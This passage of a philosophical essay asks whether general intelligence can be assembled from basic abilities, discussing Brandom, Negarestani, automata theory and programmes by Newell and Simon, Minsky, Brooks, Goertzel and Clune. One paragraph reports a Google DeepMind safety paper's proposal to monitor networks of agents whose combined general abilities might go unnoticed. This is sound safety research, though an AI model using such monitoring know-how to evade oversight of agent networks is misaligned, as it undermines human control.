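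This helps the hard parochialist's case. The ability that joins the others is just the ability to change state in response to a stimulus. That ability is simple, and many animals and machines have it, so integration would not require a different kind of ability. But someone or something still has to determine which stimulus leads to which state, and a machine with many states can have an enormous number of possible arrangements, nearly all of them useless.

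Brandom's definition also puts few limits on which abilities an algorithm can start from. He calls an ability primitive only in the sense that the algorithm takes it as given. It need not be crude or "shareable with lab rodents". Recognizing lyrical poetry or toeing the party line could be primitive. With primitives like these, it is easy to find a set that is enough. If "judging that the corridor is blocked and giving one's reasons" is on the list, the robot needs no algorithm to judge and give reasons. The hard parochialist's claim is therefore interesting only if it starts from basic abilities, which need no language.

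When Brandom calls a set of abilities sufficient, he means only sufficient in principle, and he lists three idealizations behind this. The first is that a system can connect any stimulus it can detect to any response it can produce. Brandom can respond with delight to a kitten's antics and can recognize a disgusting smell, so in this idealized sense he already has everything he needs to be delighted by disgusting smells, though he doubts that anyone could really train him to be. The second is that the system can combine any compatible connections in a single state, and the third is that it can switch between any two of its states in response to any stimulus it can detect.

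Brandom calls the ways in which actual creatures fall short of these idealizations psychological, in a broad sense. These shortcomings matter a great deal to anyone copying abilities from animals. For example, an ant may be able to sense the slope of the ground and to turn left, but be unable to turn left in response to the slope. A software engineer can usually connect one program's output to another's input more freely, which may be why sufficiency in principle seems so close to sufficiency in practice for computers.

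### Any organization whatever

If we allow any organization at all, rather than asking for a particular algorithm, a single basic ability could be enough, as long as there were many copies of it. For example, a very simple robot could roll forward unless both of the lamps in front of it are lit, and its movement could switch on a lamp in front of another such robot. This robot behaves like a NAND gate, an electronic component, and engineers can build any digital circuit, including a computer's memory, from NAND gates alone. So if any computer could have general intelligence, enough of these robots in the right arrangement could have it too.

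This is true, given the assumption about computers, but we learn nothing about intelligence from it, because it would be equally true of a pocket calculator or a chess program. An intelligent system differs from these only in how the abilities are arranged, and we haven't described that arrangement.

Functionalists who think that simpler processes make up a mind have to accept some claim of this kind. A person can judge that a corridor is blocked although no single neuron can, and these functionalists attribute this to how the person's neurons and the rest of the body are organized. Negarestani agrees in "Revolution Backwards", his essay in Pasquinelli's collection. He follows the philosopher William Bechtel in holding that the mind is special because of its mechanisms, not in spite of them, and attributes its distinctiveness to a "proper organization of right kind of realizers", where a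 realizer is whatever carries out a function.

He even says there that Alan Turing's programme puts the mind into machines "step by step, function by function, algorithm by algorithm". Elsewhere he attributes almost the same words to his opponents. The two passages are compatible, because someone can work one algorithm at a time and still hold that the algorithms are very different in kind and that only some arrangements of them will think. But he cannot then object to hard parochialists merely for hoping to build a mind out of algorithms.

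The defender of hard parochialism faces a dilemma. If the claim is that a collection of basic abilities is enough by itself, the Deep Blue car is a counterexample. If the claim is that the abilities are enough when organized in some way, Negarestani agrees with it, so it cannot be what divides the two sides. A defender who uses the first reading to predict AGI but retreats to the second when challenged has not defended the prediction. A critic who refutes the first reading has also not refuted anyone who expects to have to connect the abilities.

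Hilary Putnam, who helped found functionalism, later argued against it partly because he thought almost anything has almost any functional organization, which would make the view trivial. Suppose a rock passes through four slightly different physical states in a minute. If we label the first and third states A and the second and fourth B, the rock has gone through the sequence A, B, A, B, just like a machine that alternates between two states. If any labeling is allowed, the rock can match a run of any finite program.

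The usual reply is that a machine must also be disposed to behave correctly in situations that did not arise. The alternating machine would have stopped if someone had pressed its stop button, and nothing about the rock corresponds to that. Negarestani replies in a note to the essay that the problem affects only one standard picture of what a function is. Either way, "any organization" has to mean connections that affect what the system would do, not labels that an observer could attach afterwards.

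Leaving the organization open also makes failures too easy to excuse. Hard parochialists can blame every failure on a few missing abilities, and Negarestani has a similar excuse. He says that attempts to reconstruct the mind may fail because the description of a mental function is poorly matched to the kind of computation used to model it, so the failures don't count against the project. He may well be right, but then he too needs to give some account of which organizations to try.

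### Training and a social setting

In "Revolution Backwards", Negarestani argues that the capacities classical AI failed to reconstruct depend on dialogue with other people. He doubts that the usual definition of computation suits dialogue. A Turing machine, Turing's abstract model of a computer, takes its input at the start and takes no more from its surroundings until it has finished. Negarestani prefers interactive models, in which each move depends on what another party has just done, as in a game. The delivery robot needs something like this even to get past a person in the corridor, since the person may step aside in the same direction.

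Interaction does not by itself enlarge what machines can compute. If two robots follow programs, a single computer can run both and pass the messages between them. But a robot's partner may know or be able to do something that the robot does not or cannot, which makes it harder to say what was enough for general intelligence. If the robot learns how to defend its claims from colleagues who can already defend theirs, its basic abilities were enough only in the presence of general intelligence. Children also learn this from others, and we do not usually conclude that they lack anything. But someone who relies on such colleagues to build an intelligent robot has not shown how general intelligence could come from basic abilities alone.

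We could instead imagine a community of robots that begins with only basic abilities and develops its own language. This community is a larger system with a longer history, and the functionalist has no reason to think it impossible. Negarestani doesn't think it impossible either. He accepts that computation could in principle produce even the meanings of a language, though not by manipulating symbols alone. He thinks that flatly denying this would replace an ineffable mind with an ineffable society. He wants to know what a group of agents, whether animals or artefacts, must do to count as using language, and he thinks programmers have to answer this before they can choose their algorithms.

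Training raises a similar difficulty. A child who can count, add and subtract may be unable to do long division but able to learn it. So we have to decide whether a set of abilities must be enough to exercise general intelligence or only enough to acquire it. Brandom's discussion of automata doesn't settle this, because he allows an automaton either to have learned its responses or to have had them from the start. A hard parochialist can reasonably choose acquisition and count a learning procedure among the basic abilities. But then we also have to count what the trainers put in, because a program that learns from millions of human corrections gets some of its organization from the people who made them.

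### Ten small machines and a counter

Both the parts and the connections are in dispute, but in some cases mathematicians have settled what each contributes. A finite-state machine reads a string of symbols once, from left to right, and has a fixed number of states. Its present state and the next symbol determine its next state, and its state at the end determines whether it accepts the string. Two states are enough to tell whether a string contains an even number of a's, because the machine can switch state at every a.

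Suppose we want to accept ab, aabb, aaabbb and every other string of n a's followed by n b's, and reject everything else. We run ten finite-state machines with eight states each side by side on the same string. To describe the whole group at any moment, we list the state of each machine. There are at most 8^10 = 1,073,741,824 such lists, so the group is equivalent to one finite-state machine with at most that many states. Letting the ten machines read one another's states changes which list follows which, but doesn't add any lists.

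Now suppose the group is given runs of a's of every length from 1 to 8^10 + 1. There are more runs than states, so by the pigeonhole principle at least two runs of different lengths, i and j, must leave the group in the same state. If i b's follow each of these two runs, the group should accept the first string, which has i of each letter, and reject the second, which has j a's and i b's. But the group was in the same state when the b's began and then read the same symbols, so it must end in the same state and either accept both strings or reject both, which is wrong for one of them.

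An eleventh machine would multiply the number of possible states by eight and postpone the first unavoidable mistake. The gap is qualitative because no finite number of machines would eliminate such mistakes.

Adding a different part, a counter, closes the gap. A counter stores a whole number of any size and can add one, subtract one, and check whether the number is zero. A machine with a few states and one counter can add one for each a and then subtract one for each b. On aaabbb, the counter goes 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0. This procedure works for strings of any length: the machine accepts if the counter reaches zero exactly when the string ends, and rejects if a b arrives when the counter is already at zero or if an a follows a b.

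A machine with one counter still cannot recognize every string of n a's, n b's and n c's in a single pass, because comparing the a's with the b's uses up the count. Two one-counter machines can do it by combining their results, with one comparing a's with b's and the other comparing b's with c's. But if both counters are in one machine, so that each step can depend on either of them, the machine can do far more. In the 1960s, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky proved that such a machine can compute anything that any computer can, provided its input is suitably encoded.

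The proof depends on storing several numbers in one counter. To store the numbers 2 and 1, the machine uses 2² × 3¹ = 12. To add one to the second number, it multiplies 12 by three. It does this by taking units out of the first counter one at a time and adding three to the second counter for each, ending with 36, which is 2² × 3². To check whether the second number is zero, the machine counts off the stored value in threes. If there is a remainder, the second number is zero. A few numbers stored like this can represent the whole memory of a computer, and the control can then carry out any program on them, very slowly. To store the number 100 this way, a counter has to reach at least 2^100, which would take about forty trillion years at a billion steps a second.

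These results support both sides in part. The ten machines show that a critic can be right to say that no number of additional parts will be enough. The counters show that the missing part may be as simple as a tally. Going from one counter to two only adds more of the same, yet it removes every remaining limit on what the machine can compute. The same two counters can do much less when they work separately. So the critic cannot argue that simple parts never yield anything new in kind, nor can the hard parochialist argue that enough of them always will, because the result depends on which parts and connections we allow.

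The contrast is less sharp in real machines, because every real counter has a largest number it can hold. Nine of our ten small machines could act as the digits of a number in base eight, while the tenth kept track of whether the b's had begun. Together they would handle up to 134,217,727 a's correctly. A hard parochialist could therefore argue that the apparent difference in kind is only a difference of degree in any actual machine or brain. But the nine machines succeed because someone has organized them to carry digits, as a counter does. Nine machines that each tracked something separate would have as many states and could still fail on aabb.

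### Why computational universality is not general intelligence

If two counters and a simple control can compute anything computable, and human thinking is computable, then three trivial abilities may already seem to amount to general intelligence. Some philosophers deny that human thinking is computable. Putnam later argued for this view using Gödel's incompleteness theorem, according to which any consistent formal system that can express arithmetic leaves some arithmetical statements undecided. Negarestani thinks Jeff Buechner refuted this argument in a 2008 book.

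The conclusion would not follow even if the assumption were true. A universal machine can run every program, but that does not mean it has any particular one. If its control only adds, the two-counter machine is an adding machine. An office computer is also universal, apart from its limited memory, and it can spend the whole night displaying a screensaver. If some program would have general intelligence, a universal machine could run it, given enough time and memory, but universality does not provide that program or show that one exists.

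Rao, in *Moar Trash-talking Singularitarianism*, a collection of his tweets, says it is invalid to treat the generality of a universal Turing machine as the generality of intelligence. A person adding in her head is not a universal computer, because she soon runs out of memory, but she can still decide whether the sum was worth doing. Rao also denies that human beings are AGIs and thinks the concept is not well posed. He offers little argument for these further claims, and the first conflicts with Negarestani's definition of AGI.

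The screensaver differs from a program that could judge and decide in how it is organized. The blogger luccogzest, who studied under the philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman, bases a theory of intelligence on organization. *If Intelligence Isn't Binary, What Is It?* argues that an information-processing architecture "is not simply a list of abilities" and that two systems can plan equally well in different ways. One might represent several possible futures, compare them and revise its plan, while the other plans from statistical regularities it has learned. The essay also argues that some mechanisms, such as one for scheduling when to deliberate, create a real discontinuity between minds that have them and minds that lack them.

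A hard parochialist can accept the discontinuity. A counter is also something a machine either has or lacks, and adding one makes a sudden difference, but it is a very basic part. To show that scheduling deliberation is different, the critic would have to establish that no arrangement of basic abilities, joined by changes of state, could produce it.

The hard parochialist also has to name the basic abilities, say what connections she will allow between them, and say how much the machine may learn from agents who already have general intelligence. She has to keep the organization of these abilities modest too. If her machine succeeded only because its designers had worked out how judging and giving reasons fit together and had built this into its control, her basic abilities would be enough only in the sense that NAND gates are enough for a chess program. The gates can implement the program,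 but its ability to play chess comes from how they are organized.

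## Programmes that assemble general intelligence from parts

Several AI researchers have said which parts they would use to build general intelligence and how they would connect them. None of them called this hard parochialism, so we have to work out which of the view's four premises each researcher accepted: that intelligent behaviour is common in nature, that general intelligence is only more of it, that researchers can identify the basic abilities from below, and that integrating enough of these abilities is sufficient for general intelligence.

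### The physical symbol system hypothesis

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote some of the first AI programs in the 1950s. In their 1976 paper *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, they proposed that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". By this they meant action with the same scope as human action, so their goal was nearly as demanding as Negarestani's.

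In such a system, symbols are physical patterns, expressions are structures of symbols, and processes create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. An expression designates an object if the system can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on the object. If the delivery robot stores the expression "corridor 3 blocked" when its camera detects an obstruction, and then avoids corridor 3, the expression designates the state of the corridor. The system interprets an expression if the expression designates one of the system's processes and the system can carry out that process, as when the robot reads "take the lift" and takes the lift. General-purpose computers come close to meeting all these conditions.

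"Sufficient" has a weak meaning here. Newell and Simon held that any large enough symbol system "can be organized further" to show general intelligence, so someone still has to find that organization. They proposed heuristic search as part of it. On their account, stating a problem means giving a test for solutions and a generator of candidates, and an intelligent system generates good candidates early. A robot with four options at each of ten junctions has 4^10 = 1,048,576 possible routes, so it needs a rule of thumb, such as first trying the corridor that leads nearest to its destination.

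They admitted that nobody yet knew how a system comes to represent a new problem. The robot's designers supplied the junctions and the options. A human courier who finds nobody at the desk may realize that the address is wrong, which no search through routes would have revealed.

The programme went well for a while. Researchers built programs for puzzles, chess and scheduling, then looked for components that many programs could share, such as ways of representing goals, time and causes. Newell and Simon thought it was becoming possible to assemble large intelligent systems "in a modular way from such basic components". In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) describes how companies in the 1980s invested in expert systems, which applied rules written by human specialists. The systems often failed in new situations because the specialists also relied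 on common sense, which the rules left out. Statistical and neural methods displaced the symbolic approach in the 1990s and 2000s.

This history refutes Simon's 1960 prediction that machines would do any human work within twenty years. It is weaker evidence against the hypothesis, which sets no date. It is also unclear whether a neural network running on a digital computer counts for or against the hypothesis. *Physical symbol system*, an encyclopedia article, reports the computer scientists David Touretzky and Dean Pomerleau's argument that if any 0 or 1 in a computer's memory is a symbol, sufficiency is a given "unless one is a dualist or some other sort of mystic". Negarestani is neither, so he could accept the hypothesis in that form. If symbols have to stand for things as words do, the hypothesis is a much stronger claim, and the success of neural networks is evidence that such symbols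 are not necessary for at least some intelligent behaviour.

Newell and Simon held that a physical symbol system has sufficient means for general intelligence, and they thought that intelligence came in degrees. But they also called their hypothesis a "law of qualitative structure". On their view, a system that cannot designate or interpret anything would not become generally intelligent just by growing. They began with chess, puzzles and transcripts of people thinking aloud instead of building up from simpler abilities, and they paid little attention to what animals do.

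### Minsky's society of mindless agents

Marvin Minsky proposed much smaller parts. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), he described the mind as a large number of agents, each so simple that it needs no mind of its own. For example, when a child builds a tower of blocks, an agent called Builder only switches on other agents, one to choose where to begin, one to add a block and one to decide when to stop. Adding a block requires finding it, getting it and putting it in place, and getting it requires grasping and moving. Builder has no information about hands or blocks, and the agents that move the hand have none about towers.

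Agents also compete. Another agent, Wrecker, works to knock the tower down. Builder and Wrecker both belong to a larger group concerned with play, which competes with groups concerned with eating and sleeping. If the two are deadlocked for too long, the play group weakens and the child goes off to eat. Minsky also proposed a kind of memory in which the mind forms a connection to the agents that were active when it solved a problem, and later uses that connection to reactivate them all.

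Minsky thought that the power of a mind came from the diversity of its agents and not from a single principle, but diversity was not enough, because the agents also had to be joined "in certain very special ways". He credited the mathematician Seymour Papert with the idea that important steps in a child's development come from "new administrative ways to use what one already knows". Papert had in mind experiments in which young children watch someone pour water from a short, wide glass into a tall, thin one and say that the tall glass holds more. On Minsky's account, the children already have agents that judge height and width. They start to answer correctly when they acquire a manager that ignores both when they disagree and defers to another agent, which checks whether anyone added or removed water.

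Nobody has built the whole society that Minsky describes in *The Society of Mind*. The book consists of about 270 essays, most of them a page long, and many of its agents have a name and a function but no program. In 2005, Minsky's student Push Singh implemented part of a related design, in which two simulated robots help each other build a table. We therefore have little evidence about whether such a society would work.

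Minsky believed that combining enough basic abilities yields general intelligence, but he doesn't fit the rest of hard parochialism. He started from something a child can do and asked what it required, which is the direction Negarestani recommends. He also held that mindless agents could together form a mind, so he expected the whole to differ in kind from its parts.

### Brooks's layered robots

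The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected to the usual way of dividing a robot, in which one module perceives, another builds a model of the world, a third plans and a fourth acts. None of these modules does anything useful until the others work. In "Elephants Don't Play Chess" (1990) and "Intelligence without Representation" (1991), he proposed dividing the robot into layers by behaviour. Each layer connects sensors to motors and produces a complete but simple activity. Engineers test each layer in the real world before adding the next.

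Allen, one of his first robots, had three layers. The lowest avoided obstacles. A ring of sonar sensors measured distances, and a program treated every object as pushing the robot away, with a force that weakened with the square of the distance. The program added up the pushes and, if the total was large enough, turned the robot in the direction of the combined push and moved it that way. Another program halted the robot if something was directly ahead. With only this layer, Allen would sit in the middle of a room until somebody approached, and then move away.

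The second layer made Allen wander. Every ten seconds or so, it generated a random heading, treated it as a pull, and added it to the pushes from the obstacles. The result replaced the steering signal from the lowest layer, a mechanism Brooks called suppression. The third layer made Allen explore by choosing a distant place and replacing the random heading with one that led there. It also measured how far the robot had moved, because avoiding obstacles could take it off course.

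Suppose a chair stands between Allen and the far end of the room. No part of the robot plans a way around it. The third layer steers Allen towards the far end, and Allen turns aside when it nears the chair. Once Allen has passed the chair, the third layer corrects its heading. An observer would probably say that Allen had planned a detour.

Brooks rejected the representations of traditional AI and explicit representations of goals, but allowed "partial models of the world". Many readers thought he wanted robots to have no internal picture of the world at all, but a later historical study that borrows the title of his 1991 paper, *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes his denial.

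Brooks based his hopes for the approach on evolution, which took about three billion years to get from single cells to insects and produced human beings only in the last few million. He concluded that language, expert knowledge and reason must be "all pretty simple once the essence of being and reacting are available". Mitchell quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who similarly called deliberate reasoning the "thinnest veneer" on top of unconscious skills in perceiving and moving that had built up over a billion years.

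This is the closest that any of these researchers came to saying that general intelligence is a small addition to what insects already have. But the time evolution took is a poor measure of how hard reason was to produce, because evolution was not directed towards producing it. And if reason were simple for any creature that can already move about and react, we would expect many species to have it. Insects, fish and birds have moved and reacted very well for a very long time, and none of them does science. Brooks may still be right that perception and movement are harder to build than they look, as decades of robotics suggest.

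Brooks's original plan had eight levels, and his robot Allen had the first three. The other five would build maps, monitor changes, identify objects, plan changes to the world, and reason about how objects behave. A later robot, Herbert, wandered around the laboratory looking for drink cans to collect. It was very unreliable, but a decade later no robot built purely from such layers had surpassed it. Engineers found that the upper layers interfered with the internal workings of the lower ones, so they could not design the layers separately, and a small change at the bottom could mean redesigning the whole controller. Many later robots kept a fast, reactive layer like Allen's and put a conventional planner on top of it.

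Brooks fits hard parochialism better than anyone else in this section. He built up from abilities common in nature and expected the last step to human intelligence to be small. But he denied that anyone could list the parts of human intelligence in advance, or would know how to connect them if they had the list. He thought researchers would learn this only by building complete simple creatures first. He expected basic abilities to be enough, but thought experiments would have to settle the question.

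### Goertzel's cognitive synergy

Ben Goertzel, who did much to popularize the term AGI, centres his theory on the connections between the parts. His designs, including OpenCog, an open-source project begun in 2008, store knowledge in a shared network of nodes and weighted links. Several processes operate on this network. One reasons about facts using probabilities, another learns skills by generating and selecting small programs, and a third directs attention to whatever currently seems important.

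Each process soon runs into more possibilities than it can examine. Goertzel's remedy is cognitive synergy, in which the other processes use their own kinds of knowledge to help one that is stuck. Suppose the delivery robot cannot open a door and has 20 facts that might explain why. It could combine these into 190 pairs. If the attention process selects the five facts that have recently mattered most, only ten pairs remain. If reasoning still fails, the robot can try pushing the door a new way, and the result gives it another fact to reason about.

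Goertzel argues that if general intelligence depends on all the main processes helping one another, a system with most of them may perform far worse than its share of the parts would suggest. He has used this to explain why nobody has found a good way to measure partial progress towards AGI. The explanation is plausible, because a car with 90 per cent of its parts may not move at all. But it also means that a disappointing result is weak evidence against the theory until someone has built the whole system.

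Goertzel's group has since rewritten the system as OpenCog Hyperon, which has its own programming language and is meant to work alongside neural networks such as language models. A 2023 description presented it as a framework still under development. No published test has shown the combined system handling anything close to the range of tasks that humans can.

Goertzel thinks that combining parts is enough for general intelligence only if the parts help one another in the right way. Some of his parts, such as reasoning about probabilities, are not basic abilities in the sense hard parochialism intends, and he chose them using a theory of what a whole mind needs. His view is therefore closer to Negarestani's than his emphasis on assembling components might suggest.

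### Specialists and the patchwork hypothesis

Nick Szabo, best known for his work on digital money, came up in the conversation between Negarestani and Mackay for his algorithm-by-algorithm view of the mind. His argument is partly economic. He points out that in 1900, mental arithmetic was a leading sign of intelligence. Machines now do vastly more arithmetic than people, and hardly anyone thinks of it as intelligence. Szabo expects machines to take over other abilities in the same way, each with a specialized method. He argues that even if general intelligence exists, specialized machines would easily outcompete it in the market.

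Szabo is an unusual hard parochialist, if he is one at all, because he expects algorithms to cover one human ability after another but doubts that combining them produces a further thing called general intelligence. His economic argument is not relevant to Negarestani's question, since a machine that could decide which sums are worth doing would be valuable even if it were slow at arithmetic.

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind think that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork", a network of specialized agents that each fall short of AGI but have complementary skills and tools. Their main concern is safety, and most safety methods instead assume that AGI will arrive as a single system that its developers can test. By AGI they mean a system that can do any task that humans can routinely do, a less demanding definition than Negarestani's.

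For example, four agents could together produce a report on a company's finances that none of them could produce alone. Agent A divides the work. Agent B searches for news and company filings, agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income, and agent D writes and runs code to find trends. Agent A then combines the results in a summary. In a larger network, agents could find one another through shared communication protocols, which are standard formats for requests and replies, and could pay for skills they lacked.

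The paper gives lower cost as one reason to expect this. A company has little reason to pay for the most capable model if a specialized one can read invoices well enough. A network might acquire general abilities gradually, or suddenly if someone introduced a better program for distributing the work. People might not notice at first, because tests of the individual agents would not reveal it. The paper therefore suggests monitoring the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete, and looking for clusters of agents that keep working closely together.

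In the paper's example, agent A has to understand the request, decide what a good report needs, notice if C's figures conflict with B's news, and write a sensible conclusion. The more of this A can do, the less the generality comes from combining narrow agents. The paper also says that the agents might be copies of a single model. If so, they would differ only in their tools and instructions, and the model would already have most of the group's general abilities.

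The case for a patchwork also relies on the weaknesses of single agents. Tomašev and colleagues put most models' time horizon on software tasks at under three hours, meaning roughly that the models can manage tasks that take a person up to that long. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, put one model at sixteen hours or more in "Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models" (May 2026). Single agents may therefore need less help from a network than Tomašev and colleagues assumed, though cheap specialists could still be attractive.

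The patchwork hypothesis hardly resembles hard parochialism. The agents in its network already read, write and follow instructions, so their abilities are not basic. The hypothesis is only that a network might reach general capability before any single agent does, and it does not cover how common intelligence is in nature. It also allows a network to hire people for narrow or physical tasks and still count as AGI in a weaker sense, as long as the agents set the goals and coordinate the work.

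| Programme | Parts | Connections | What should be enough | Premises missing or doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newell and Simon | Symbols, expressions and processes | Designation, interpretation and search | A large system, suitably organized | Abstraction from below; quantity in part |
| Minsky | Mindless agents | Agents that switch on, block and manage others | A diverse society with good managers | Quantity; abstraction from below |
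| Brooks | Simple, complete behaviours | Upper layers replace signals in lower ones | More layers, each tested in the world | Sufficiency, which he treated as a bet |
| Goertzel | Kinds of memory, with a process for each | A shared network; processes help when others get stuck | All the main processes in synergy | Abstraction from below; quantity |
| Tomašev and colleagues | Agents that already use language | Delegation, protocols and markets | A dense network of complementary agents | Prevalence; quantity; abstraction from below |

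Negarestani's work has something in common with these programmes. Mackay described *Intelligence and Spirit* as a "tentative patchwork of specifications for interlocking functional modules", which later researchers could replace with better ones. Unlike Brooks, Negarestani writes the specifications first, and unlike all five programmes, he includes the ability to revise one's own standards in them.

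### Why combining the parts is hard

AI researchers often talk as though most of the parts are already available. *Problems in AI research and how the SP System may solve them* (Wolff, 2021) quotes Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, as saying that "many of the conceptual building blocks" for human-like intelligence "are already here", though some pieces are missing. One of these, in his view, is a way to turn language into knowledge that a machine can reason with.

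In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) calls this approach the manual path to AI and divides it into two phases. Researchers first discover the building blocks and then work out how to combine them. He says that nearly everyone works on the first phase and that few people mention that the second will be enormously difficult. His "very partial" list of building blocks has 58 entries. Some are abilities, such as planning and modelling other minds, but most are techniques for building or training neural networks, such as ways of storing past experience or adjusting the speed of learning.

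Doubling the number of blocks roughly quadruples the number of possible pairs. Each of n blocks can pair with n − 1 others, but n(n − 1) counts every pair twice, so there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Clune mentions successful projects that combined between about six and thirteen blocks. Six blocks have 15 pairs, thirteen have 78, and all 58 have 1,653.

Clune also points out that researchers have to find the right version of each block. With three versions of each, every pair of blocks gives nine combinations to test, or 14,877 in total. Testing pairs would miss any problems that arise only when three or more blocks are present, and there are 30,856 groups of three, before counting versions. There are 3^58, or about 5 × 10^27, ways to choose one version of every block.

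Engineers avoid having to test everything by limiting which parts can affect one another and by using standard connections. If the 58 blocks all used a common protocol, like the agents in a patchwork, engineers would need 58 adapters instead of 1,653. But a protocol only ensures that one part can read another's messages. It would not solve Clune's second reason for pessimism, which is that a block can work well with some blocks and badly with others. His third reason is that nobody would know which part to fix when a system of many opaque, learned modules failed. He also doubts that small research teams, whose members build their careers on publishing several papers a year, would spend a decade on something like the Apollo programme.

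Adding an ability can make a system worse. Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, warns that having one system that is good at language and another that is good at perception doesn't mean anyone can build a system that is good at both. He suggests representing integration by positive and negative interactions between abilities. Suppose seeing, mapping and speaking would each add 10 points to a delivery robot's performance, and that seeing and mapping help each other, which adds 5. A robot that can only see and map scores 25. If speech takes computing time away from both, and this lowers the contribution of seeing by 8 points and of mapping by 6, the robot with all three abilities scores 30 + 5 − 8 − 6 = 21. The numbers are invented, but with interactions like these, "enough" abilities could be fewer than the designers already have. Brundage thinks this matters for forecasts about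 jobs, because many jobs combine abilities, as when a waiter brings food and talks to customers.

Wolff tries to avoid the problem by using one mechanism for everything. His SP System stores all its knowledge as patterns and processes it by compressing information, so he expects different kinds of knowledge to combine easily. He considers the system a firmer foundation for AGI than any alternative, but his examples are small, such as working out the grammar of "two kittens play".

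Clune proposes instead that a learning process discover both the blocks and their arrangement. He calls this an AI-generating algorithm. It would search for the structure of neural networks, learn how those networks should learn, and create increasingly difficult tasks for them. He considers the tasks the hardest and least studied part. Programs have become superb at Go by playing against themselves, but playing Go will not teach a program to drive or write poetry.

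Clune has two arguments for this approach. One comes from computer vision, where programmers first wrote whole systems by hand, then designed features such as edge detectors and let a program learn how to use them. Since about 2012, programs have learned the features too, with better results. The other is that Darwinian evolution, an unintelligent process, has already produced human minds from very simple beginnings. This shows that such a process can work, but Clune admits that evolution needed "unfathomable amounts of computation" and that nobody knows how to abstract what mattered about it.

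If this approach works, nobody will need to identify basic abilities from the bottom up, so it would bypass that premise of hard parochialism. It would also leave open whether the resulting minds differ from insects in degree or in kind. Researchers have since taken a middle course with language models. They chose the architecture and training method largely by hand, but the models acquired many separate abilities from human writing without anyone designing each one.

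### The first-step fallacy

All of these programmes have had early successes. The first fallacy Mitchell identifies in thinking about AI is to treat such successes as steps on a continuum towards general intelligence. People described Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and the language model GPT-3 as such steps. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the first-step fallacy, a phrase he took from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a pioneer of machine translation. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

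A monkey climbing a tree gets closer to the moon, and would get closer still in a taller tree, but no tree is tall enough to reach it. The people who reached the moon did not do so by improving on climbing. Dreyfus thought the corresponding obstacle in AI was common sense. A program can play chess without common sense, so better chess programs don't bring AI any closer to having it.

Newell and Simon had a reply, because their evidence covered more than one program's improvement at one task. Chess programs had gone from making legal moves to competing with serious amateurs, and other programs had begun to handle language, vision, speech and design. Newell and Simon wrote that any limits to the hypothesis "have not yet become apparent". They might have added that we know trees have a maximum height and how far away the moon is, but nobody has measured the distance to general intelligence.

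How much a success should count depends on how likely it would have been if the approach were a dead end. Suppose someone gives an approach a 20 per cent chance of leading to general intelligence. She thinks an approach that leads there would produce a good chess program with probability 0.9, and that a dead end would do so with probability 0.8. By Bayes's rule, a good chess program should raise her estimate only to about 22 per cent. Now suppose instead that the approach produces a system that does well on many tasks nobody designed it for. If she gave this a probability of 0.5 for an approach that leads to general intelligence and 0.1 for a dead end, her estimate should rise from 20 to about 56 per cent. Dreyfus was right about chess, but early success can sometimes be evidence.

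AI systems can do far more kinds of tasks than when Mitchell wrote in 2021, which makes the proponents' reply stronger than it was in 1976. However, most of this growth came from large models that learned their abilities together, so it gives much less support to the idea that researchers can build abilities separately and connect them afterwards.

Clune offers a deeper reason for caution about early successes, which is that a score can be a bad guide even when it measures exactly what we want. Nobody could breed intelligent creatures from bacteria by selecting those that did best on IQ tests, because they would all fail. Similarly, someone who wanted a microwave oven centuries ago would have been wrong to reward inventors for heating food faster, because the oven came out of research on radar. If general intelligence is like this, some of the real steps towards it may not look like progress,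 and some impressive programs may not lead to it.

This makes it hard to assess any programme by its intermediate results, but researchers can make it easier by stating in advance what their next additions should achieve. Brooks did this better than most with his eight levels, which specified what a successful approach should produce after avoiding, wandering and exploring. By 1998 it was clear that robots built purely from his layers had not got far up the list.

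## Whether the difference is one of degree or of kind

Brooks expected human reason to be a small addition to what insects can already do. He was relying on something like the second premise of hard parochialism, that general intelligence differs only in quantity from the intelligent behaviour common in nature. The best-known version of this premise comes from Charles Darwin. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), he compared the minds of people with those of apes and other advanced animals, and concluded that the difference was "one of degree and not of kind".

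Darwin called the difference immense. He imagined an ape judging itself dispassionately and admitting that, although it could plan a raid on a garden and crack nuts with stones, it could not shape a stone into a tool, much less do mathematics. He underestimated apes' ability to make tools. In the 1990s, researchers taught Kanzi, the bonobo whose name Negarestani borrowed, to strike sharp flakes from stones and use them to cut a cord to reach food.

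Darwin mainly argued that memory, attention, curiosity, imitation and even reason occur in animals, sometimes only in an early form. He also argued that a lamprey is mentally much further from an ape than an ape is from a person, and that countless intermediate creatures fill the larger gap. Some opponents said that only humans were capable of abstraction and self-consciousness. Darwin replied that these might be incidental results of other advanced faculties, which came mainly from the long use of a highly developed language. He then asked at what age a baby becomes capable of abstraction.

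Being unable to date the change does little to settle whether the difference is one of degree or of kind, because a new ability can arise gradually. Nobody can name the day on which a child learned to read, yet a reader can do something that a newborn cannot do at all. Similarly, a species may change by small steps until something new becomes possible, as when an animal's feathers become long enough for flight. Darwin's remark about language suggests that he allowed for this. If using language gradually strengthened other faculties until abstraction appeared, then changes of degree produced an ability that the earlier creatures lacked.

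### Cells, tissues and skilled hands

Some biologists now extend Darwin's continuum to living things far simpler than the animals he had in mind. Researchers in basal cognition study memory, learning and decision-making in organisms without brains and in the cells of larger organisms. Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, works with planarians, flatworms that can regrow a whole body from a fragment. A piece from the middle normally grows a head at one end and a tail at the other. Levin's group briefly exposed such pieces to a drug that closes the channels through which neighbouring cells exchange electrical signals, and some pieces grew a head at both ends. When the researchers later cut these worms again, in plain water, the fragments again grew two heads, even though their genes had not been altered.

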